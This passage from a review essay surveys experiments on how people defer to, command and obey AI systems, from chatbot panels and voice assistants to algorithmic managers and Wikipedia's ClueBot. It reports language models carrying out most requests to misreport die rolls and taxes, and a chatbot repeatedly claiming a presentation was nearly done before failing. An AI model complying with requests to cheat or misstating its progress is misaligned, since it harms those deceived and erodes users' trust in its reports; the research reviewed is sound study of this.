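These results are compatible with those from the moral dilemmas. Someone in a laboratory loses nothing by contradicting a synthetic voice, while a worker who contradicts the employer's software may worry that the employer will reject the work. If this explains the difference, the pressure comes from the employer, and it should grow when the employer formally places an AI above the worker.

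Norms also affect whether people want to consult an AI at all. In *Would I regret being different?* (2025), Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes asked 245 people in Britain to imagine being new at a consulting firm and unsure how to write a market analysis. They read that either their boss or their colleagues usually went to one source for help, an AI tool or a senior analyst. They then read which of the two sources they had chosen themselves and that the client was disappointed with the report, and rated their regret on a five-point scale.

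Regret was 0.89 points higher after using the AI than after asking the analyst, and 0.25 points higher after departing from the office habit than after following it. Using the AI added about 1.14 points of regret in offices where people usually asked the analyst, but only about 0.62, roughly half as much, where they usually asked the AI. Blame may explain part of the remaining difference, because an analyst can share the responsibility for a bad report and participants blamed the technology less readily than they blamed a human.

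Kornowicz and colleagues found that whether the habit was the boss's or the colleagues' made no significant difference to participants' regret after a failure. That is surprising if power gives a person's example more weight, but the boss in the story never recommended the AI or threatened anyone who avoided it, so the boss's power played little part. The participants also only imagined the decision, and the experiment did not measure their reliance on advice. A new analyst may well avoid AI to prevent such regret, but the experiment did not test that.

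### When several AIs agree

People can now ask several chatbots the same question, so a majority opinion could come entirely from machines. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) studied this with 348 people on a Japanese crowdsourcing platform. Each participant judged 50 cases of one kind: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet a partner again. Participants made a first prediction, saw predictions and short explanations from one, three or five AI advisers, and then decided. Each adviser was right in exactly 70% of cases, compared with 64% for participants' first predictions.

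In two of the three tasks, three advisers helped more than one did. Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% in the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% in the dating task. There was no significant gain in the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task.

When a participant's first answer differed from that of a panel of three advisers, the participant was much more likely to switch if the panel was unanimous. For income, people switched in 84% of such cases if the panel was unanimous and 44% if it was split. The figures were 56% and 28% for reoffending, and 63% and 35% for dating. A single dissenting adviser therefore considerably weakened the panel's influence, much as one dissenter can in a human group. With five advisers, a three-to-two split gave no significant gain in accuracy in any task.

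Unanimity is a good reason to trust advisers if they make their errors independently. Three independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time will all be right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of cases and all be wrong in 0.3³ = 2.7%. When they agree, they are right in 34.3 ÷ (34.3 + 2.7), or about 93% of cases. If they always make the same mistakes, they are still right only 70% of the time when they agree. Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers had all learned from the same 500 cases, so they were probably somewhere between these extremes. The same caution applies to a finance manager who asks three chatbots about travel costs, because the chatbots may have learned from much the same text.

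Participants described following the panels both because the panels seemed right and because they felt pressure. One felt that the majority "seemed more correct", while another said that "Repeated similar opinions felt pressuring." The correlations support these explanations less clearly. Feeling pressured was associated with more switching in only one of the nine groups, and thinking the AI intelligent in two. With 18 correlations to test, chance alone would produce about one such result. Ratings of pressure were also low, between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Tsuchiya and Baba presented the advisers in a more human-like way to 88 of the participants, but this did not raise conformity pressure on average.

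### Advisers that hold back, and advisers that share your reasons

An AI can also gain authority by sometimes giving no advice. In Wolczynski and colleagues' personal finance experiment with 455 participants, everyone received advice on the last two of eight decisions. People who rated their own financial skills highly accepted it 53.3% of the time if the AI had earlier withheld advice and 38.2% of the time if it had always advised. For everyone else, the figures were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that was not significant.

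Wolczynski and colleagues propose saved effort as the explanation, but holding back may also have made the AI look more discerning. Participants whose AI held back had read that it would give input only when this was likely to help, but the researchers chose the silent rounds at random. If so, the AI gained influence over confident users by seeming selective when it was not, although its advice happened to be good and accepting it did them no harm. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the participants who experienced the silences had also read that description.

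The reasons an adviser gives can matter as much as its conclusion. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. For example, someone who valued caring for others above achievement had to choose between going to a close friend's birthday and preparing for a presentation. One adviser told her to go because being there shows care, another told her to go because it would strengthen her reputation, and the third told her to stay at home because a friendship lasts longer if she doesn't overextend herself.

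When participants chose which adviser they would ask about a similar problem, 40% chose the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision, 31% chose the one that matched both, and 29% chose the one that matched only the decision. People may have wanted a challenge from someone who cared about the same things. But Park and colleagues inferred each person's preferred decision from a questionnaire about values instead of asking for it. A person who cares most about friends may still want to stay at home and prepare, in which case the advice classed as opposite would have matched what she wanted.

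The preference faded when participants considered the same advisers for new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or screening job candidates. Many then wanted no AI at all, declining every adviser in 38% of choices about whom to let act on their behalf, compared with 12% of choices about whom to consult in the same situations. An AI can thus have enough authority for people to consult it but not enough for them to let it act. The finance manager, for example, might welcome the software's view on travel costs but refuse to let it move the money.

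### Does the AI deserve its authority?

People defer well if they follow an AI more when it is right than when it is wrong. Tsuchiya and Baba's results for panels of three allow a rough test of this. The table shows how often people who initially disagreed with the panel's majority switched to its answer.

| Task | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Split, majority right | Split, majority wrong |
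|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

People responded strongly to whether the advisers agreed but hardly at all to whether they were right. In two tasks, people switched to a unanimous panel's answer slightly more often when the panel was wrong than when it was right, although unanimous wrong panels were probably rare and the differences may be noise. Each adviser gave an explanation, but the explanations do not seem to have helped people spot the errors.

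People can follow an AI too often when it is wrong and still follow it too little overall. In the dating task, these participants' median accuracy with one adviser was 64%, while the adviser was right 70% of the time, so the typical participant would have done better by copying it every time.

Other experiments also show that AI advice can influence people without being accurate. In Hou and Jung's experiment, people moved their answers more than halfway towards a random number attributed to an "Artificial Intelligence System". Aydin and Malle's AI persuaded people towards whichever side of a legal case the researchers had assigned to it. In Venerina and colleagues' study, people agreed with answers that most people would reject after a synthetic voice offered only a sentence or two of moral philosophy.

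Current AI systems make the problem harder because they tend to answer even when they are likely to be wrong. Wolczynski and colleagues trace this to how developers optimise them. For example, suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with a 10% chance of being right would score 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by leaving a blank, so developers who select for high scores will get a model that guesses. If the test deducted one point for a wrong answer, guessing would score 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points on average, and the model would do better to leave a blank.

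Language models often write in a confident and persuasive style, which Tsuchiya and Baba mention as a possible cause of overreliance. A model's guesses would do little harm if they sounded like guesses. A person's confident tone is some evidence that they are right, because most people sound less sure when guessing, and a colleague who is often confidently wrong loses credibility.

A chatbot can gain authority from its tone alone when people interpret its confidence as they would a colleague's. Suppose a colleague is right 70% of the time, and sounds sure in 80% of the cases where she is right and 40% of those where she is wrong. When she sounds sure, the chance that she is right is 0.56 ÷ (0.56 + 0.12), or about 82%. Suppose a chatbot is also right 70% of the time but sounds sure in 95% of cases, whether it is right or wrong. When it sounds sure, the chance that it is right is still 70%.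 A manager who interprets its tone as she would the colleague's will put that chance at about 82%, which is 12 points too high. Something like this may have happened to the executives who became overconfident about Nvidia's share price after consulting ChatGPT.

Feedback could correct such mistakes, as it did for the rock-paper-scissors players, who saw after every round whether the program had been right. The finance manager can compare last year's drafts with what each department spent to see how far to trust the software's figures. But a recruiter who rejects an applicant on an AI's advice will probably never learn whether the applicant would have done well.

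## Does giving orders to an AI assistant make people feel and act powerful?

An adviser helps a person decide, whereas an AI assistant carries out what the person has already decided, such as ordering a pizza, sending an email or negotiating a price. Fast and Schroeder suggested that commanding something that seems like a low-power human makes people feel powerful. If so, assistants could give a small sense of power to millions of people who have never had staff, and might also make them somewhat bolder and more overconfident, as power does.

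### What could make an assistant feel like a subordinate

Giving an AI assistant a name and a human-sounding voice should make users feel more powerful when they give it orders, because power is a relation between people. Few people feel powerful when they use a light switch, even though it works reliably. Obedience and a deferential manner should also strengthen the feeling, since they are signs of low rank.

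An assistant that seems autonomous could make its owner feel either more or less powerful. Obedience means more when the assistant seems able to disobey, so one with some initiative may feel more like an employee and less like a switch. But an assistant that reorders the groceries before anyone asks leaves its owner with less to command, and the owner may start to feel managed.

Giving orders to an assistant might also not make people feel powerful at all. Part of what makes a boss feel powerful may be that subordinates do the work when they would rather be doing something else and could refuse or resign. An assistant can't resent an order, so its obedience is no evidence that the user has power over it. An assistant can also misunderstand, and someone who has asked for jazz three times and got the weather forecast probably feels less powerful than before.

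An assistant's design doesn't determine how users rank it, and some place it above themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, describes users who addressed the AI as "Master" and called themselves its servant, in some cases over more than a hundred exchanges. Some of this was role-play. In the study's analysis of AI as an authority, the most common role for the AI was expert or mentor. In the next most common, users placed themselves above the AI.

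### Ordering pizza by voice

The experiments that come closest to testing the idea are about shopping. Tassiello, Tillotson and Rome (2021), in *Alexa, order me a pizza!*, asked owners of voice assistants to imagine relaxing at home at the weekend and ordering food or drink by voice. Some imagined buying a low-involvement product, which people choose quickly and with little thought, and others a high-involvement product, which people choose with more care.

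In three small experiments with 74, 111 and 111 participants, people were more willing to buy the low-involvement product in each pair. On a seven-point scale, their average willingness was 5.6 for a basic pizza and 4.7 for a gourmet one in the first experiment, 5.3 for a basic pizza and 4.0 for a birthday cake in the second, and 4.7 for juice and 3.5 for champagne in the third.

Tassiello and colleagues then gave 226 assistant owners the usual recall exercise and asked them to imagine ordering a pizza. Recalling their own power raised people's willingness to buy from 4.7 to 5.3 for a basic pizza and from 4.3 to 5.3 for a gourmet one. People who already feel powerful therefore seem readier to buy. But they recalled having power over people, so the assistant didn't cause their sense of power.

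The last experiment measured felt power instead of manipulating it. 241 owners imagined ordering either juice or champagne, then rated how powerful they felt and how willing they were to buy. Those ordering juice felt more powerful (5.5 versus 4.8) and were more willing to buy (5.4 versus 4.5). In the statistical model, felt power accounted for 0.16 points of the gap of about 0.88 in willingness to buy, or 18%. Tassiello and colleagues conclude that voice assistants suit simple purchases partly because customers feel more powerful when making them.

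Even that modest share is doubtful, because one of the model's key coefficients, −0.36, lies outside its printed confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.60. The larger problem is that every participant imagined using a voice assistant. Without a group that ordered the same juice on a screen or from a shopkeeper, the experiments can't show that the assistant made anyone feel powerful, and Tassiello and colleagues concede that the effects may not be specific to voice assistants. People probably buy juice more readily than champagne through any channel, if only because it is cheaper. Power also made people readier to act in the blackjack experiment by Galinsky and colleagues, which involved no assistant.

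No later experiment appears to have added the missing comparison or repeated the work with an assistant that participants could talk to. The claim that commanding an assistant makes people feel powerful is therefore still a reasonable guess that has not been tested directly.

### Feeling capable is different from having power over others

There is better evidence that AI gives people a sense of agency, the feeling that they can reach their own goals, than that it makes them feel powerful. One participant in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* gained some agency, but no power over anyone, when he photographed a broken door and ChatGPT helped him identify the part he needed to fix.

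The study followed 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore who used chatbots daily in the spring of 2025. They kept video diaries and gave interviews of about two hours at home or at work. The researchers sorted participants' reported gains into five kinds: getting tasks done, thinking clearly, handling emotions, dealing with other people, and dealing with institutions. Participants reported the last kind least often.

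Some of these gains changed people's relations with others. One parent who had known nothing about autism services could now judge whether a clinician was worth listening to. The clinicians still control the services, but they have lost whatever power came from being that parent's only source of information. A woman in Singapore said male colleagues had respected her more since she began using AI to draft emails and prepare for meetings, which is a gain in status. Another participant credited AI with helping her get an abusive manager fired, although someone else had the power to dismiss him.

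Feeling more capable also made people more forgiving of a chatbot's failures. A business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors, and it repeatedly told her it was nearly done. Ten hours before the meeting, it failed, and she had to make the slides herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her with bigger things, including leaving a religious cult. In the early experiments on algorithm aversion, people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, but they had no past benefits to weigh against the errors.

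The gains were largest among people whose lives were unstable, such as a woman with several jobs who had lost a parent and drifted away from her friends. People with little confidence in their judgement were more likely to defer to the AI, and some took its fluency as proof of their shortcomings. Hardly anyone felt more able to influence the labour market, government or AI. A German actor who used AI every day described "a feeling of powerlessness" about what it would do to society.

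All of this evidence is self-reported by committed users, and people who gained nothing from chatbots had probably stopped using them before the study began. Google, which sells a chatbot, funded the research and employed several of the researchers. The researchers stress that interviews can't show whether people became more capable or only felt more capable.

One experiment had less encouraging results. In *Large Language Model Use Impact Locus of Control*, Fu, Antone and colleagues (2025) had 462 Americans write a summary for their LinkedIn profile. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from one of three versions of GPT-4. One used its default style, another wrote in an active first-person voice, and the third wrote impersonally and stressed outside influences. Before and after writing, participants rated four statements such as "I'm my own boss" to measure their locus of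 control, which is how far people believe that they themselves determine what happens to them.

Employed participants' belief in their own control rose slightly (by 0.048 points on a five-point scale), while that of participants without a job fell slightly (by 0.03). The difference is statistically significant but is only about a fifth of a standard deviation. More importantly, Fu and colleagues found no significant difference between people who wrote with AI and those who wrote without it. The task may explain the difference between participants with and without jobs, since summarising a career is pleasant for someone who has a job and less so for someone who is looking for one.

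Fu and colleagues also watched recordings of the writing sessions. They judged that employed people regenerated suggestions until they got one they liked, while unemployed people tended to accept whatever appeared. But the AI wrote a larger share of the text for employed participants (55%) than for unemployed ones (47%), which fits poorly with the idea that the unemployed were more passive.

People's sense of control may depend more on who gives the instructions than on whether AI is involved. In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025), people replied to emails in three ways: without AI, by prompting an AI, and by answering an AI's questions so that it could write the reply. Answering questions may save effort, but people felt less agency and control doing it than in either other condition. The differences were large, although the reported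 statistics imply only about 12 participants.

People can also feel that they caused an action without feeling that they caused its results. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) separates whether people feel that they caused the computer's response to an instruction from whether they feel that they caused its final consequences. A manager might feel sure that she made the assistant send an email but feel much less responsible for the distress of the employee who read it. If people do respond this way, they could enjoy the control that an assistant gives them without feeling answerable for how they use it.

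### Does acting through a machine remove the checks on harm?

Gratch and Fast argue that giving orders to an AI assistant can make people feel and act powerful. They draw on research on people who act through others, such as a client who leaves the hard bargaining to a lawyer. These people tend to believe they are behaving ethically while showing less kindness to those affected. They also receive less blame when something goes wrong and expect less retaliation. An AI assistant puts the same distance between the person who gives the order and the person who suffers from it, and it lets the user choose how tough or honest to be. Gratch and Fast review studies in which people were more willing to deceive when acting through AI agents.

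Distance can also make people fairer. In experiments by de Melo and colleagues (2018), people who programmed an agent to act for them treated others more fairly than people who dealt with others directly. One explanation is that people who write instructions in advance think about what is fair in general rather than about winning the argument they are in.

Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) looked into this disagreement in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*. They asked people which negotiation tactics they would accept, including lying and emotional manipulation. Some participants answered for themselves, and others were told their answers would program an agent. Inexperienced negotiators accepted more deception when an agent would do the deceiving. Experienced negotiators were comfortable with questionable tactics either way.

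In their third study, Mell and colleagues had people program an agent to negotiate for real money, then practise against another agent before finalising the program. One encounter with a tough opponent made people much more willing to have their own agent lie. The user's recent experience may therefore matter as much as the distance. Gratch also co-wrote this paper, so it is not independent support for the argument he made with Fast.

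### Asking a machine to cheat

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) is a larger and more independent test. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported each one, earning one cent per point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program report for them, which they instructed in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is one, report six". Others chose a set of example reports for the program to learn from, which could be honest, somewhat inflated or all sixes. The rest set a seven-position dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second study with 801 people made delegation optional. About half of those who had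 the option used it, and their results were nearly the same.

| How the rolls were reported | Approximate share of people who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| By the participant | 95% |
| By a program following the participant's rules | 75% |
| By a program trained on examples the participant chose | 50% |
| By a program with a goal the participant set on a dial | 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how much people have to admit to themselves. Someone who writes "if one, report six" has spelled out a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit has only expressed a preference and left the program to work out the rest. Similarly, to hide an overspend, the finance manager might have to ask an analyst to move December's flights into January's accounts. With software, she could set a target of 120 for travel and not ask how the program met it.

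The counting method probably exaggerates the differences. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been honest 14% of the time, about as often as the participants were. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the size of the reported rolls, but random settings would raise the reported rolls too. Some participants may have set the dial carelessly or picked a middle position as a compromise, without quite intending to cheat.

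These studies show that vague instructions make cheating easier, but they don't show that commanding a machine makes people bolder than commanding a person. To test that, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a chatbot. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not ask for significantly more cheating from the chatbot than from the human. In a later study, participants earned money and then had an agent report it for a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross. They intended the chatbot to declare 82.9% of their income and the human agent 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

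If people felt unchecked power over machines and this made them less ethical, those gaps should have been wider. But each participant wrote both instructions, which may have encouraged them to ask the same of both agents. The studies also didn't measure how powerful people felt. Answers to questions about guilt and related emotions showed no clear pattern, so the studies offer little support for the psychological part of Gratch and Fast's argument.

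Human and AI agents differed much more in how often they complied. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the die-roll instructions, with a bonus for doing what the person who wrote them wanted. Across the die-roll and tax tasks, human agents complied with roughly 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models complied with about 95% of these requests in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. The wording of the instructions doesn't explain the difference, because many people still refused instructions written for a chatbot, and the chatbot still complied with instructions written for people.

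In the die-roll task, 55 of the 390 instructions to the chatbot asked for full cheating. At a compliance rate of 95%, about 52 of those requests lead to a false report, compared with 22 at 40%, the higher of the two human rates. So even if people's requests to machines are no worse than their requests to each other, machines carry out more than twice as much of the requested cheating. Human subordinates are a check on the boss because some of them refuse, and the experiments support this part of Gratch and Fast's argument best.

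People may also seek out agents that won't refuse. In another experiment, participants chose an agent after seeing how each had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

The compliance rates are out of date. Köbis and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all released in 2023 or 2024, and newer assistants may refuse more or less often. A general reminder about fairness and integrity changed GPT-4's behaviour but mostly failed with the other three models in the die-roll task. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's message. Such a ban is hard to use in practice, because a company would have to foresee each kind of cheating, and a user who wants to cheat will not add it.

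The stakes in the die-roll task were also tiny, and cheating cost only the researchers money. A manager who has an assistant reject job applicants or deliver bad news harms people she may later meet. Leaders' reluctance to delegate such conversations limits how much harm they can do through an assistant, but that reluctance depends partly on how warm the assistant sounds. In one of the experiments by Raveendhran and colleagues, 1,199 people imagined managing a team of 20 and read an email that ChatGPT had written to an overwhelmed employee. Those who read a warm version were willing to use the AI for 32% of their communication with staff, compared with 22% for those who read a distant one. As assistants get better at sounding kind, leaders may delegate more of the conversations in which they would otherwise have to face the person affected.

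## Do people obey an AI that has been placed above them?

Some AI systems give people instructions rather than taking them. On some delivery platforms, software assigns riders their deliveries, fines them for delays and can suspend their accounts. Riders who want to keep earning have good reason to follow the software's instructions, even if they disagree with them.

### Compliance and legitimacy

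Compliance means doing as one is told. Legitimacy means people accept that whoever gives the order has the right to give it. Either can occur without the other. A tenant may pay a rent increase that he thinks the landlord had no right to demand, and a driver who accepts the government's right to set speed limits may still speed.

Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, apply this distinction to AI at work. Employees may have to follow a system they distrust, or may trust its advice without accepting its right to direct them. Suppose two offices use the same AI to recommend how to divide up work among staff. In the first, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the second, the recommendations become default assignments, and employees must justify any departure. The AI has far more influence in the second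 office.

Workers can easily end up obeying an AI supervisor whose authority they don't consider legitimate. They may obey because their employer ties their pay to following the AI's instructions. Legitimacy depends on what they think of the arrangement, including whether they had a say in it and whether they can argue with it. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers' needs from workplace AI, found that AI in a managerial role made compliance the default and left workers worse off if they deviated. Workers low in the hierarchy had little part in shaping the system and saw mainly their own assignments. With human managers, they had been able to ask questions and negotiate exceptions.

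We therefore can't tell much from behaviour alone about whether people see an AI's authority as legitimate. If the finance manager's company let the budgeting software block every purchase above a department's limit, all the department heads would stay within their limits, even those who thought the limits absurd.

Experiments with robots suggest that formal position can make people comply, but that people object more to some orders than to others. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews this research and reports that people protested more when a robot asked them to continue a tedious computer task than when a human did. In another experiment, people were less likely to comply with punishments that a robot administered. But when people worked with both a human and a robot, whichever had authority influenced them more.

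### Orders to harm someone else

Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023, *Journal of Business Ethics*) tested whether people would obey an order that most people would think wrong. In the first of their four experiments, 491 people imagined being a human resources officer at a company that had to cut salaries. They recommended a cut of between $0 and $5,000 for Jamie Williams, a 28-year-old assistant who earned $38,500 and was the single parent of a two-year-old. Their supervisor then told them that single parents are likely to be absent more often, and that the cut should be $4,151. Each participant's supervisor was either Alex Davie, a senior specialist, or CompNet, an AI program. All participants read that the supervisor controlled their evaluations, promotions and pay rises.

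Lanz and colleagues measured obedience with the weight of advice formula, as how far participants moved from their first figure towards their supervisor's. Participants moved 31% of the way towards a human supervisor's figure and 24% of the way towards an AI supervisor's. If the supervisor proposed a cut of $4,150, someone who had first proposed $1,000 would end at about $1,977 under the human and $1,756 under the AI.

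The second and third experiments used the same story but varied the supervisor's apparent ability to think ahead and to feel. In the fourth, participants recommended a bonus for a partner they believed was a real single parent. The supervisor told them to give only 8 cents, saying that single parents of young children are often tired or distracted.

| Experiment | Participants | Supervisor | Obedience |
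|---|---|---|---|
| First | 491 | Human | 0.31 |
| | | AI | 0.24 |
| Second | 443 | Human | 0.37 |
| | | AI said to have emotions and high computing power | 0.27 |
| | | AI said to have no emotions and low computing power | 0.27 |
| Third | 447 | Human with strong empathy and foresight | 0.42 |
| | | Human with little empathy or foresight | 0.26 |
| | | AI | 0.27 |
| Fourth | 320 | Human | 0.40 |
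| | | AI | 0.29 |

People obeyed the AI less than they obeyed an ordinary human supervisor every time. The differences were small, at 0.24 to 0.29 standard deviations in the first, second and fourth experiments.

The results also show considerable obedience to the AI. In the bonus experiment, participants moved 29% of the way towards the AI's figure, compared with 40% for the human's. A company's AI would have the same total effect as its human managers if it issued 38% more such orders than they would have, and software can issue orders very cheaply.

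### Moral judgement or doubt about the machine?

Lanz and colleagues propose that people obey an AI less than a human because it seems to have less of a mind, and so seems less fit to make moral decisions. The third experiment supports this, because people obeyed a human who lacked empathy and foresight as little as they obeyed the AI. The second experiment does not support it, because people thought an AI with emotions had more of a mind than one without (3.29 versus 2.47 on the rating scale) but obeyed it no more. Lanz and colleagues suggest that people may also blame a more human-like AI more for a bad order, which would cancel any gain in obedience.

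In the first experiment, Lanz and colleagues used a language model to compare participants' written reasons with their answers to questionnaires. The reasons correlated at 0.28 with how much of a mind the supervisor seemed to have, and at 0.27 with how prejudiced it seemed. They pursued the first explanation, partly because earlier research pointed to it, though their own data supported it only slightly better than the second.

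Moral disapproval of the order can explain why people resisted both supervisors, but it can't by itself explain why they resisted the AI more, since docking a single parent's pay is equally wrong whoever suggests it. That requires some further belief about the AI. People may think that a machine has no right to decide such things, which is a moral judgement about its legitimacy, or they may just doubt the figure it suggested.

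Doubt about the forecasts could account for much of the result. Each order rested on a forecast that a single parent would be absent more or perform worse. In the bonus experiment, participants could earn up to 20 cents if their recommendation matched the partner's performance, so whether they obeyed depended partly on whether they believed the forecast. Lanz and colleagues acknowledge that participants may also have assumed that a human supervisor knew something personal about the employee. The gap between human experts and an algorithm was slightly larger in Hou and Jung's second experiment, although its questions had no moral content.

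Some of the gap may reflect extra deference to humans rather than extra suspicion of AI. The gap was larger among people who said they generally obey their bosses without dissent. It was also larger among people who were optimistic about AI, which a simple distrust of technology would not easily explain. These comparisons were exploratory, though. In addition, none of the four experiments included a harmless order, such as an instruction to order more printer paper, so they can't show how much the immorality of the instruction contributed to the gap. If the gap were just as large for a harmless order, immorality would explain little of it.

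### Lower pay without protest

People might be more likely to resist an order when it lowers their own pay. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a workplace built inside the video game Minecraft. The 382 workers were Minecraft players who tried to make an iron pickaxe in each of three ten-minute rounds while a manager's avatar watched. After each round, the manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the worker received a bonus of 0, 20 or 50 cents accordingly.

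In this experiment, two working programs rated the workers, whereas many experiments only tell people that an AI is judging them. One program applied rules about how quickly a worker moved through the steps towards a pickaxe. The other was a decision tree, which sorts cases using a series of questions, and it was trained on ratings from people who had watched recordings of the game. The human managers were participants who had finished the practice session first, and some of them received recommendations from the rule-based program.

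| Manager | Average bonus per round | Workers' sense of fairness | Workers' motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 29¢ | baseline | baseline |
| Human advised by rule-based AI | 26¢ | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Rule-based AI | 18¢ | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Decision-tree AI | 11¢ | lower | lower |

The rule-based AI paid about 40% less than the human managers, yet workers thought it just as fair on average. Workers had rated their own skill at the game before they started. Under a human manager, those who got a lower rating than they had given themselves felt much less fairly treated than the rest. Under the rule-based AI, this difference was roughly half as large. Dong and colleagues think people take a low rating from a machine less personally because they don't see disrespect in it. When a human delivered ratings that the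 same AI had helped to shape, workers' sense of fairness again depended heavily on whether the rating matched the one they had given themselves.

The pay cut was small relative to workers' total earnings. Including the $7.80 fee that all participants received, workers earned about $8.67 for three rounds under a human manager and about $8.34 for three rounds under the rule-based AI, which is 4% less. The decision-tree AI, which did provoke resentment, cut total earnings by about 6%. Workers never learned what other managers paid, so nobody knowingly accepted less than a colleague.

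The rule-based AI may also have caused little offence because it was not significantly more likely than human managers to rate workers below their own estimate. It paid less mostly because it hardly ever rated anyone as advanced, so workers rarely got a higher rating than they expected. Missing a bonus they never expected is easier for people to bear than a demotion. This may partly explain why average fairness held up, but it can't explain why low ratings hurt less when they came from the AI.

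The evidence on effort is thinner than the evidence on fairness. The motivation score averaged workers' answers to four questions, on enjoyment, effort, pressure and choice, so only one was about how hard they had tried. Motivation fell by an estimated 0.07 under the rule-based AI and 0.14 under the decision-tree AI. Only the larger drop was statistically significant, but the margin of error for the smaller one ran from a drop of 0.20 to a rise of 0.05, so the rule-based AI could have lowered motivation just as much.

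### Effort when an AI grades the work

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) studied how people behave when an AI evaluates them. They paid 208 Americans to write captions for 20 photographs and told each participant that either ChatGPT or a human would grade the captions for interest, effort and accuracy. Each caption in the top 30% for its photograph earned an extra dollar, so participants could more than triple their $8 fee.

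Participants with an AI grader wrote longer captions than those with a human grader (251 characters versus 229) but spent less time on each (85 seconds versus 94). They also pasted text into 20.1% of their captions, compared with 10.4% for those with a human grader. Almog and colleagues then had both ChatGPT and three graduate students grade every caption. Among captions of the same length, both ChatGPT and the students gave lower marks to those written for ChatGPT, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation.

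People responded to the payment scheme by producing more text, but they seem to have taken less care over it. Copied text doesn't explain the whole difference in quality, since captions with pasted text got better marks from the human graders. Participants also expected less pleasure from a high mark given by ChatGPT than from one given by a human (4.09 versus 4.41 on a five-point scale), which suggests that they valued a human's approval beyond the dollar. A manager who looked only at output would have missed the difference in quality, because people working under the AI wrote more. The human graders even gave their captions slightly higher marks on average, before any adjustment for length.

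The savings would tempt many employers anyway. Grading all the captions with ChatGPT cost $11.67 and took a day of programming, while having the graduate students grade them cost $6,480.

### Workers trust AI managers less

The Minecraft result appears at first to conflict with research by Li and Bitterly, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, who found that workers trust AI managers less than human ones. They surveyed 400 food delivery riders in Shenzhen and Linyi, China. For half of the riders, an algorithm alone assigned orders, penalised delays and decided dismissals. The other half used the same app but also had human managers, who met them daily, corrected unfair assignments and helped them challenge penalties. The riders who also had human managers trusted the system more.

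That comparison can't show whether riders cared about the humans or about what the humans did for them, because a manager who gets a fine cancelled is useful as well as kind. Li and Bitterly therefore asked 400 American employees to imagine delivering food under either an AI or a regional manager, with the same pay and monitoring. They still trusted the AI less. Li and Bitterly attribute this to benevolence, the belief that a manager cares about the people under them. In further studies with more than 1,500 employees, the gap mattered more in a personal crisis than in routine matters such as an ordinary request for time off.

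The two results are compatible. Making a pickaxe is routine, nobody in the game needed a favour, and a person can keep working hard for a manager they don't trust. Trust should matter more to a rider who crashes his scooter and misses three deliveries, because he needs the manager to make an exception. The riders under the algorithm trusted it less but kept working. They had fines and suspensions to avoid, and perhaps few other jobs to go to. Their compliance doesn't show that they accepted the algorithm's right to dismiss them, and algorithmic management may also lower their status.

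### How Wikipedia's editors limited a bot

Wikipedia's editors are volunteers, so no employer can use wages to make them comply. In 2010, Wikipedia considered giving a program called ClueBot the power to undo edits it classified as vandalism, such as spam or profanity. Ostern, Thatcher and colleagues studied the debates over its approval in a January 2026 *MIS Quarterly* article, which CU Boulder Today summarises in *The rise of the bot boss* (2026).

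ClueBot judged editors' work and sometimes reversed it, but it did not give them orders, so they had no opportunity to disobey at the moment of decision. They could not persuade it either, because it had no way to consider an argument. But like every Wikipedia bot, it needed human approval before it could run. Editors took their objections to the committee that decided what ClueBot could do, and the committee went back to the developers, who changed the program. Thatcher calls this a "bot-human-bot negotiation". After weeks of public debate, ClueBot had refined rules and narrower powers, and editors had formal ways to challenge its judgements. CU Boulder Today reports that error rates fell over time.

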